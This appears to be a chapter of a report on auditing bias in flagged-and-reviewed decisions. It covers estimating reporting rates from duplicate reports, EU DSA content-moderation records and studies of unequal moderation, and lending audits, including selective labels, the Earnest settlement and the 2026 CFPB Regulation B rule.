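Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that public systems that combine reports about AI in this way are not yet in mainstream use. The American consumer finance regulator runs a public complaint database but passes each complaint to the company concerned instead of looking for patterns. Academic researchers have found troubling trends in the same complaints.

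### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

The weak point of the test is b, which the administrator has to assume. For some kinds of problems, an analyst can estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) does this for problems that residents report to their city, such as fallen trees. If a neighborhood sends few reports, either it has few problems or its residents seldom report them, and an analyst cannot tell which from the number of reported problems alone. Liu et al. use duplicate reports of the same incident to separate the two.

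In their model, reports of an incident arrive independently at a constant average rate per day. The first report shows that the incident exists. The analyst then counts further reports until the city inspects the problem or a time limit passes, and estimates the rate as

duplicates / days of exposure

with both totals taken over many similar incidents. If residents send 12 duplicates in 40 days of exposure, the rate is 0.30 reports a day. Under the model, the average delay between an incident and its first report is 1 divided by the rate, or 3.3 days. If another neighborhood sends 6 duplicates in 40 days, its rate is 0.15 reports a day and its average delay is 6.7 days. If every incident disappeared after 10 days, nobody would report about 5% of incidents in the first neighborhood and 22% in the second.

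The first report doesn't count toward the rate because every incident in the data has one, so including it would make residents seem quicker to report than they are. The analyst must also avoid ending the count in a way that predetermines the result. For example, stopping just before the second report would always give zero duplicates.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They estimate that a hazard involving a tree in poor condition takes an average of 2.2 days to be reported in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical root, sewer or sidewalk problem, the delays are 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighborhoods report similar problems three times as fast as others. Reporting is faster where incomes are higher and where more residents are white or have college degrees. The number of reported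 incidents per tree was slightly lower where reporting was faster, so it would have been a poor guide to these differences.

Tropical Storm Isaias damaged trees across the city on August 4, 2020, and because the time of the damage was roughly known, the predicted delays could be checked against actual ones. Across 30 bins of incidents grouped by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays were strongly correlated (0.88). For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing types of incident or neighborhoods than at estimating the delay for a single incident. The main model treats about two thirds of incidents as ones that could never receive a second report, so the estimated delays depend heavily on the remaining third.

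The method can't supply b for mortgages, because a refusal happens to one applicant and no independent witness can report it again. Liu and colleagues say the method does not easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in an apartment. They suggest that it could work for 911 calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. Using it there would show whether some neighborhoods call sooner, but testing parity in flagging would also require the race of the person reported.

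Auditors who ignore reporting gaps can carry them into their own measures. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of how New York handles complaints, warns that its equity measure has this problem because it divides escalated cases by complaints. Auditors can also correct for the gaps by using inspections that no report triggered. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million New York reports with such inspections, including visits by rodent inspectors to randomly chosen blocks.

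### Repeated flags on one post

On social media, the duplicate method would be useful mainly for estimating how many violating posts nobody ever flags. Several people often report the same post, according to Meta's *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* (2022), but a platform doesn't need these duplicates to measure the delay before the first flag, because it knows when each post appeared. In one case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a Facebook post had been up for nearly two years before anyone reported it.

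The assumption of a constant reporting rate would fail, because posts get much of their attention early. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that Yahoo Answers users reported half of the bad posts within 10 minutes. An auditor could allow for this by counting flags per thousand views instead of per day. The auditor could also easily remove repeated flags from the same person, such as the three that one user filed in the Oversight Board case, if the log identifies who flagged each post.

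Coordinated flags are much harder to deal with. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) describes fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly organized mass reporting of critical posts on the platform Weibo. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes reporting campaigns that harass sex workers and LGBTQ+ people. Suppose one group's posts receive 12 duplicate flags from independent users in 40,000 views, or 0.30 per thousand. If a campaign adds another 48, the rate rises to 1.5 per thousand, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that users notice this group's violations five times as readily as they do.

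Even independent flags might not show that a post broke the rules. A city inspector can check whether a tree has fallen, but two flags on a post may mean only that two people disliked it. The flag rate would then reflect both how alert users are to violations and how hostile they are toward the author. Most reports on Yahoo Answers were valid, so this problem may be small on some platforms.

An auditor could use only posts that reviewers confirmed as violations, but the results would depend on the reviewers' judgment. Reviewers also never judge some posts, because Meta automatically closes reports that nobody reviews within 48 hours. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram post that users reported six times. Meta's systems rejected or automatically closed four of the reports, and human reviewers rejected the other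 two. The Oversight Board later condemned the post, but an auditor who trusted the earlier outcomes would have counted all six reports as mistaken.

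## Content moderation records

A large social media platform finds suspect posts by scanning uploads with software and by taking reports from users. The software may then remove a post automatically or send it to a queue, where a human reviewer removes it, restricts it or leaves it up. The author can appeal a removal, and a user can appeal if their report led to no action. Software alerts and user reports therefore both count as flags, and removing or restricting a post counts as an action.

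Many of the public records of these steps exist because of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. The records cover some outcomes much better than others:

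| What happens to a post | Record outside the platform | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody flags it | None | Nobody |
| Software flags it and a reviewer leaves it up | None for the individual post | Nobody |
| A user reports it and the platform leaves it up | One more in the total of user reports | The public |
| The platform restricts it | A statement of reasons | The author, and the public in a version without personal data |
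| Someone appeals to the platform | One more in the totals of appeals and outcomes | The public |

### The Transparency Database

A *statement of reasons* is the notice that a platform must send to a user whose content or account it restricts. By law, the notice must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule the content broke and the ways to seek redress, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). Platforms also send a copy to a public database, but must first remove personal data. The database does not contain the moderated content either, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

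In September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over six months, or about 21 million a day. It reported that 43% of decisions were fully automated. Many of these statements have little to do with speech. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that aggregates the data, notes that a few marketplaces dominate it, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight of the largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025.

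The database records only restrictions, so posts that a reviewer left up cannot appear in it. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires every statement to name at least one restriction, such as removal, demotion or account suspension, and the system rejects statements that name none.

Each statement must specify whether the platform acted on its own initiative or after a report, whether software detected the content, and how far the decision was automated. These fields alone can't tell an auditor why software detected a larger share of the removed posts in one language than in another. Suppose the database lists 1,000 removals in each of two languages, and software detected 800 of the posts in the first language and 400 in the second. These 2,000 statements fit three explanations: the software is too quick to flag posts in the first language, it works badly in the second, or people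 who speak the second report more posts.

The schema has no field for the author's group, the model's score or the reviewer. The field for the post's language is optional. Platforms must list the countries where a restriction applies, but this list does not show where the author lives. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements, found that platforms enforce the vast majority of decisions uniformly across Europe, so the country field has the same value for most authors.

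Even with a complete log, an auditor would have to exclude fully automated removals from the parity test, since Δ is always zero when every flag leads to action. But the field that records automation is unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram classified no statements as fully automated, although both described extensive automated moderation in their own reports. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, yet dated nearly all the decisions to the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

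The database is also incomplete, even as a list of actions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, as counted in the database and in the platforms' own reports for the same six months:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
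| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The database contains fewer than 1% of the actions YouTube reported. If statements are missing more often for some languages than for others, a comparison of removals by language could be badly wrong. The Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the platforms on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

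An auditor also has limited time, because the public can download the daily files for only 18 months.

### Transparency reports

The largest platforms must also publish summary reports twice a year. The first set to use a common template came out in early 2026, and its categories now match those in the database, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the reports include figures on user reports, the action platforms took on them, and the outcomes of appeals, broken down by type of content, country and month.

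These figures are totals from part of a review log. They include reports that led to no action, so an auditor could divide actions by user reports to get a rough action rate for posts that users flagged. But the totals are not broken down by author group, and several users may report the same post. The number of actions is also in doubt. Snapchat's report lists 2,961 actions after notices of illegal content from ordinary users and organizations, while the database has 1,755,538.

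The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is. The European Commission announced on November 30, 2026 that Meta must provide easily accessible reporting tools on Facebook and Instagram within four months (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Reports in some language could rise in 2027 because of the new tools, without any change in violations or reviewers' habits.

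### Published error rates

Platforms also have to publish how accurate their automated moderation is. *Recall* is the share of violations that a system catches, and the false-flag share (ξ) is 1 minus its precision. The last column below is calculated from the platforms' figures, as Trujillo and colleagues list them:

| Platform | False-flag share | Recall | Accuracy | Implied share of violations in the tested cases |
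|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 52% | 100% | Below 2% |
| Instagram | 3% | 73% | 100% | Below 2% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 87% | 99% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 4% | 93% | 92% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 95% | 84% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 93.8% | 91.8% | About 96% |
| X | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 13.7% | 0.15% | 98.9% | About 1% |

When violations are rare, a moderation system can be highly accurate and still miss many of them. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, a system that catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 2 other posts makes 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.995%, even though it misses almost half the violations.

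The three measures together do reveal something about the cases behind them. Let v be the share of violations among the cases a platform tested. The system misses a share v(1 − recall) of all cases and wrongly flags a share v × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. These errors add up to 1 − accuracy, so

v = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

In the earlier example with 200 violators among 1,000 people, the flagging system's accuracy is 88%, its precision two thirds and its recall 80%. From these measures, the formula correctly gives the share of violators as 20%. An auditor could then work out that the system flagged 10% of innocent people. If platforms published these measures by language for a random sample of all posts, an auditor could test parity in flagging between languages without a review log.

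The published numbers don't appear to come from such samples. TikTok's imply that about 96% of the cases were violations, which cannot be true of everything its users upload. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. These figures match the recall and precision in the table, so TikTok's "recall" seems to be the share of the violations it dealt with that its systems handled without human review. Violations that nobody found would not lower it. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of cases. It may have averaged each one separately across countries.

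The DSA requires these measures in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would give an auditor a separate false-flag share for each language group. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead. Arabic and Turkish are not official EU languages, so even full compliance would leave out many of Europe's minorities. If a platform's own reviewers decide which flags were right, their biases will affect the error rates.

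### Appeals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. It also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Platforms therefore define violations differently, so their reversal rates are weak evidence of which one makes more mistakes.

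Users can also go to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. Unlike the Transparency Database, it includes posts that platforms left up. Of the decisions it could review, the center overturned 63% of those to leave content up and 52% of those to remove it. For alleged hate speech, it overturned 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave posts up and 45% of 77 decisions to remove them.

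These percentages omit most of the center's cases. In 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, the platform did not supply the content, and the center found for the user by default. Counting these default decisions as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. Because users choose what to dispute, neither figure estimates how often platforms are wrong.

### Data that researchers can request

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a way to get records that are not public. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms must give access to data for research on systemic risks in the EU and on how well platforms reduce them. The Commission's database guide lists this as a possible way to get the content behind a statement of reasons. A researcher studying discrimination in moderation could in principle also request the posts that reviewers cleared, the source of each flag and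 the model's score. Those records would make up a review log, and adding a sample of posts nobody flagged would bring it close to a full log.

Getting the data may be difficult. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reports that the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data, such as the number of likes and comments on a post. Internal review decisions are more sensitive. Platforms may also never have recorded the author's ethnicity or religion, in which case researchers could not get it from them.

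### Evidence of unequal moderation

A study of unequal moderation can compare the people who write posts or the people whom posts attack. The parity test compares writers, since their posts are the ones removed. Comparing targets tests whether a platform protects some groups from abuse better than others.

The most thorough recent study of removals is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026). The researchers collected all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, each ten minutes after it was posted, and sampled 540,000 in eight languages. Three native speakers labeled each sampled tweet according to Twitter's hate speech policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

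Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. Users may have deleted some of them, and account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, accounted for just 8.6%. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets that broke no rules, depending on which factors the researchers controlled for. The researchers found no link between language and removal, but hateful tweets are so rare that the study could have detected only a large difference.

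Unlike the official records, this sample includes tweets that nobody flagged and a judgment of each tweet that does not depend on the platform. But it contains only the final outcome of moderation. If Twitter had removed 30% of hateful tweets in one language and 10% in another, the sample would not show whether Twitter's software missed more of the tweets in the second language or its reviewers cleared more of them.

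They therefore simulated both steps, with software ranking tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement and human moderators working down the list. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each language, the process prevented a meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Results varied because the languages differed in the volume of tweets and in how well the software ranked them. So moderators who apply the same standard to every tweet can still protect speakers of some languages much less, because the worst posts in those languages never reach the moderators. Twitter's actual removals showed no clear sign of such a gap, perhaps because it removed so little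 for being hateful.

Other researchers test the software directly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used bots to send messages to AutoMod, the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch, and recorded which ones it blocked. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful content. The study also compares messages aimed at different groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services to see which groups and ways of writing they moderate too much or too little. Because the researchers choose the messages, they know what each one contains and can compare how the software treats similar content. These tests isolate unequal flagging, but they cannot detect unequal review because no human reviewer takes part.

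*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines human judgment alone by having people from different groups rate identical comments and indicate whether they wanted them removed. The predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants, all higher than for white participants. It was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. Differences in how toxic participants found the comments did not fully explain these gaps. The same post could therefore attract more reports from one audience than from another, or be judged differently by different reviewers. But because the study didn't vary who wrote the comments, it doesn't show bias against any group of authors.

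The best-known dispute over language concerns Meta's handling of posts about the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which reported in 2022 that the company had removed too many Arabic posts and too few Hebrew ones. BSR had internal data and found possible causes in both flagging and review. Meta's systems detected potentially violating posts at a higher rate in Arabic, and Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

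Researchers without that access can do much less. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and had ten Arab annotators judge each of the 448 they received. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules. This suggests that many removals were mistakes, or at least that Facebook and its Arab users interpret the rules differently. However, the posts are a small action log, and users are probably more willing to submit removals they resent. The study also has no Hebrew posts for comparison, so it cannot show whether Facebook treated Arabic differently or at which step any difference arose.

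### What stands in for the group, and which tests are possible

Most of these studies use language as a proxy for group membership. Language is easy to detect and directly affects how well software works, but it only roughly indicates which group an author belongs to. Arabic speakers include people of many nationalities and religions, and many members of a minority post in the majority's language. Using language in the parity test also requires assuming that posts in both languages break the rules equally often in the same context. Researchers could check this assumption, at least for hate speech, with a labeled sample like that of Tonneau and colleagues. Dialect or the topic of a post could also serve as a proxy, but topic is risky because it can also determine whether a post breaks the rules.

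| Record | Type | What an auditor can test | What the parity test still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Database | Action log | Removals per user or per post, with an outside count for each language | Flagged posts left up; the author's group |
| User reports in transparency reports | Totals from part of a review log | A rough action rate for all authors together | Figures for each group; posts flagged by software |
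| Error rates in transparency reports | Summary figures | Parity in flagging between languages, if they come from random samples of posts | Reviewers' decisions |
| Appeal figures | Totals of disputed decisions | Reversal rates for all users together | Flagged posts nobody disputed; the author's group |
| Data for vetted researchers | A review log or nearly a full log, if the platform supplies it | The parity test, with language or dialect as the group | The author's actual group |
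| Tweets labeled and rechecked by researchers | Sample of all posts | Removal rates for violating posts in each language | Which posts the platform flagged |
| Test messages sent to software | Experiment on flagging | Parity in flagging | Human review |
| Deleted posts supplied by users | Action log | Share of removals that were mistakes, with similar posts from a second group | Flagged posts left up; a comparison group |

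## Lending records

A lender's software can approve some applications and deny others before any employee opens the file. An audit of the employees' decisions then covers only the applications the software left undecided. Those decisions can look fair even if the lender as a whole approves far fewer people from one group.

### From application to decision

In the usual process, a model estimates each applicant's risk of default. The lender automatically approves applicants with a low estimated risk and denies those with a high one. It refers the rest to an *underwriter*, an employee who decides whether to lend. C = 1 if the applicant would default, R = 1 if the lender refers the application (the flag) and Y = 1 if the underwriter denies it (the action). Unlike in DWP's process, R = 0 covers both the safest applicants, who are approved, and the riskiest, who are denied.

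A lender can deny applicants before any referral. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled an investigation of the student lender Earnest, describes three stages of automated checks. The first two included "knockout rules", thresholds that every applicant had to meet. Until June 2023, one of these rules denied non-citizens without a green card before they could submit a full application, so they would not appear in a log of completed applications. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations on approval and price, and Earnest had no set way of recording these exceptions. Earnest denies the state's allegations.

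### Parity in the middle band, disparity overall

In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and underwriters approve half of the applicants referred to them from each group.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 600 | 400 |
| Referred to an underwriter | 200 | 200 |
| Denied automatically | 200 | 400 |
| Approved by an underwriter | 100 | 100 |
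| Denied by an underwriter | 100 | 100 |
| Approved in total | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) |

An auditor with a log of referred applications would find a denial rate of 50% in both groups, so Δ is zero. Knowing the total number of applicants would not reveal a disparity either, because the model refers 20% of each group. Yet the lender denies 300 people from the majority and 500 from the minority, and the whole difference comes from automatic denials. In this case, a log of every denial would be more useful than the review log, provided the auditor also knew how many people applied.

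American lenders must tell applicants why they were denied, but the stated reasons may not identify the rule responsible. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's employees chose reasons from a menu that lacked some of the model's inputs, and picked another reason when the real one was missing. According to the Attorney General, when software failed to generate a reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had declined the application.

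Equal denial rates don't prove that the underwriters were fair either. Suppose the two groups have the same spread of true risk, but the model overstates the risk of every minority applicant. It approves the 400 safest minority applicants and refers the next 200, although it automatically approves majority applicants who are just as safe. Underwriters who judged risk for themselves would approve most of these 200 people. If they approve only half, they are either stricter with the minority or relying on the model's score, and the logged denial rates are equal in both cases.

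Auditors commonly start with the *adverse impact ratio*, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 50% of minority applicants and 70% of other applicants, the ratio is 0.71. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues explain in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that a low ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. In that case, minority applicants are riskier, and the model and the underwriters may both be accurate. To distinguish this from discrimination, an auditor needs to know who would have repaid.

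### The missing repayments

Because of selective labels, the auditor has no repayment outcomes for the 300 majority and 500 minority applicants the lender denied. Suppose everyone the lender approves takes the loan, and 49 of the 700 majority borrowers (7%) and 50 of the 500 minority borrowers (10%) default. If none of the denied applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants would be 4.9% for the majority and 5% for the minority. If all of them would have defaulted, the rates would be 34.9% and 55%.

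These ranges allow default to be equally common in both groups, as the parity test assumes, or several times as common in either group as in the other. They also show why a lender's accuracy figures can mislead. A model may predict default well among borrowers and still deny many people who would have repaid, and the repayment data would include none of those mistakes.

An auditor can sometimes prove that the lender had a better option, even without knowing whether denied applicants would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) judge a lending algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups' approval rates. An error means approving someone who would default or denying someone who would repay. An alternative that does at least as well on all three measures and better on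 at least one is a *less discriminatory alternative*, an idea that also appears in American discrimination law. An algorithm with no such alternative is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier*.

The auditor can measure the approval gap without repayment data, by computing the algorithm's decision for every applicant. Only the error rates depend on the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues assume that the existing algorithm was right about everyone whose outcome is missing, which is the most favorable assumption for it. If an alternative still does better under this assumption, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

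Suppose an algorithm recommends denying everyone with a short credit history, but underwriters overrule it and approve 60 of every 100 such applicants, of whom 54 repay. Denying all 100 would be a mistake in at least 54 cases. Approving all 100 would be a mistake in at most 46 cases, counting the 6 applicants who defaulted and assuming that all 40 the underwriters denied would have defaulted too. Approval therefore causes at least 8 fewer mistakes per 100 applicants. If these figures hold in both groups, and 20% of minority applicants but 10% of majority applicants have short histories, approving everyone with a short history would also cut a 20-point gap in the algorithm's approval rates to 10 points.

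The proof works only if underwriters overruled the algorithm often enough. If they had approved only 40 of the 100 applicants, and 36 had repaid, the repayment rate would still be 90%. But the auditor could reach no verdict, because denying everyone might be a mistake in as few as 36 cases, and approving everyone might be a mistake in as many as 64 (the 4 who did not repay and the 60 who were not approved). If the underwriters had approved nobody, it would be possible that none of the applicants would have repaid.

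The paper's theorem requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults among every type of applicant, so the method offers little help with strict automatic denials, which caused the whole disparity in the earlier example. The paper is a preliminary version, and the researchers have not yet applied the method to real loans.

### Filling the gap by assumption

The auditor can estimate the error rates themselves under a stronger assumption, that approved and denied applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. The auditor can then weight the approved applicants to represent everyone with the same details. If a lender approves 60 of 100 similar applicants and 54 of those 60 repay, each approved loan counts as 100/60 loans, which gives an estimate of 90 repayments had all 100 been approved.

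Liu and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if the decision-maker also used "soft information", such as an interview or a document missing from the data. An underwriter who used it well would have denied the riskier applicants, so fewer than 90% of all 100 applicants would have repaid. The assumption is least plausible for the middle band, which lenders refer to underwriters partly to use such information.

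Lenders face the same problem when they build a new model from past loans. Some use *reject inference*, which assigns assumed outcomes to denied applicants. The simplest form assumes they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same details. Other versions assume denied applicants are worse risks by a margin the lender chooses. If the lender doubles the assumed default rate in the last example, it counts 8 defaults among the 40 denied applicants instead of 4. The repayment rate for all 100 applicants then falls from 90% to 86%, and the lender's records don't show which figure is right.

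The chosen margin can also carry an old disparity into a new model. In the earlier example, the lender would apply it to 50% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants. If the lender had wrongly denied many of those minority applicants, the new model would learn from defaults that never happened. An auditor who receives a lender's training data should therefore find out which outcomes were observed and which were assumed.

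### Mortgages and other credit

The United States has unusually good public records of mortgage decisions. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many lenders must report individual applications, including denials, along with each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. An auditor using such data would find the gap between 70% and 50% that did not appear in the review log. But the data do not record whether borrowers repay, and the public version omits credit scores and the results of automated underwriting. The auditor therefore would not know whether software or an underwriter caused the gap, or whether a difference in risk explains it.

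For other consumer credit, by contrast, lenders know who repaid but generally do not know applicants' race, because the law prohibits them from asking. When Coots and colleagues studied an American online platform that makes personal loans, they had to rely on race inferred from names and addresses. The platform's software approves and prices every loan without human intervention, so an auditor would have no reviewers' decisions to use in the parity test.

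The researchers compared profits instead. If a lender's interest rates reflect risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk. Among the 79,251 loans they studied, all made in 2019, loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women earned 9.1%. The platform therefore seems to have offered Black borrowers and men relatively favorable terms.

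The platform's practice of seeking higher returns on riskier loans doesn't explain the pattern, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. The researchers could not see the platform's own risk scores, so they trained a model on the same information. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

This is useful evidence about loan pricing, but it covers only people who received loans. The platform could have denied many creditworthy Black applicants and still earned the same returns on the loans it made.

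### A British lender's examiners

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied loan decisions at a British lender that offered small, short-term loans, on average about £290 at an annual rate of 663%. When a new customer came into a branch, a rotation system assigned them to one of the examiners working that day, who approved or rejected the application but had no say over the amount or the interest rate. The study covers 45,507 applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

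Applicants were randomly assigned to examiners, so the researchers could compare marginal applicants, as in the earlier study of bail judges. They measured long-run profit as everything the borrower paid the lender minus everything the lender paid out, including on later loans. If examiners hold every group to the same standard of long-run profit, marginal applicants from each group should be equally profitable.

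| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants and people born in Britain | £570 higher for immigrants | 2.5 points lower for immigrants |
| Older and younger people | £348 higher for older people | 14.4 points lower for older people |
| Women and men | £10 lower for women | 8.3 points lower for women |

Only the profit differences by immigration status and age are statistically significant. Marginal immigrants brought in £767 in profit, compared with £197 for marginal applicants born in Britain, so examiners were turning away immigrants who would have been more profitable than some of the people they accepted. An ordinary comparison of average profits put the gap at only £102 and wrongly suggested a bias against women.

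Dobbie and colleagues blame the examiners' bonuses, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. Most of the lender's profit came later, from customers who kept borrowing. The researchers argue that immigrants and older people were more likely to miss early payments than other applicants who were just as profitable in the long run, so examiners protecting their bonuses rejected too many of them.

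This explanation fits the default figures, but they are imprecise. The 14-point difference between older and younger applicants would be large if real, but it could be due to chance. Immigrants mostly met examiners who shared their ethnic background, while applicants born in Britain could meet any examiner. Some of the £570 gap may therefore reflect differences between examiners rather than one examiner treating two groups differently.

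Even so, the study shows how much an audit depends on the choice of C. The same decisions look biased if good borrowers are defined by long-run profit, but not if they are defined by avoiding early default. Neither measure shows whether the loan was good for the customer, which is doubtful at such high interest rates. The examiners also had discretion only over applicants whose credit scores exceeded the lender's minimum. If that minimum excluded too many immigrants, the disparity would not appear in this study, as with the log of referred applications in the earlier example.

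### What American law asks lenders to show

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic, such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking policy that produces a disparity without sufficient justification. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have read the two main federal statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), to prohibit both. In an impact case, the plaintiff identifies a policy that produces a statistically significant disparity, and the lender must then show that it needs the policy for a legitimate purpose. The only such purpose courts have accepted in lending is creditworthiness.

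On April 22, 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rejected this reading of ECOA by publishing a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the act. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer law group NCLC, the regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

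The rule took effect on July 21, but courts may not agree with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, as KPMG notes in *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Mortgage lenders can therefore still face federal disparate impact claims. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are among the states that keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

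The two standards require different evidence. Under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, a 20-point gap in approval rates is not by itself illegal. An investigator would ask whether the model used race and whether underwriters treated similar files differently because of race. Δ could help answer the second question, but it cannot prove intent. A model that never uses race would usually pass under this reading, no matter how many minority applicants it denied.

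Under an impact standard, the automatic denials matter most. An investigator needs approval rates for all applicants and the effect of each rule. The investigator then needs repayment data to test the lender's claim that a rule measures creditworthiness. That claim is hardest to check for a rule that denies everyone it applies to, because denied applicants have no repayment record on the loan (the selective labels problem).

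The standards can also conflict. Coots and colleagues found that they could correct their model's errors by including race and gender, but a lender that did so would violate the law against treating applicants differently by race or gender.

### The settlement with Earnest

Massachusetts had already applied its own law to AI lending. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports that Earnest agreed to pay the state and change its practices. The state's main example of disparate impact was an input called the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with an applicant's college. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used this input until September 2017. The state alleged that the input was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and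 loan terms.

An auditor could examine such an input by rescoring past applications without it and counting the changed decisions in each group. This requires the model and the applicants' data, but not underwriters' decisions. Repayment data would help show whether the input predicts default well enough to justify the disparity.

The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires annual fair-lending tests of the models and the knockout rules, and annual monitoring of any underwriters' decisions, so it covers the automatic stages that a review log omits. Earnest settled without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether the input was unlawful. The state based its claims partly on ECOA, but it also alleged that using the input was an unfair practice under Massachusetts consumer law. The CFPB's rule does not change that state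 law.

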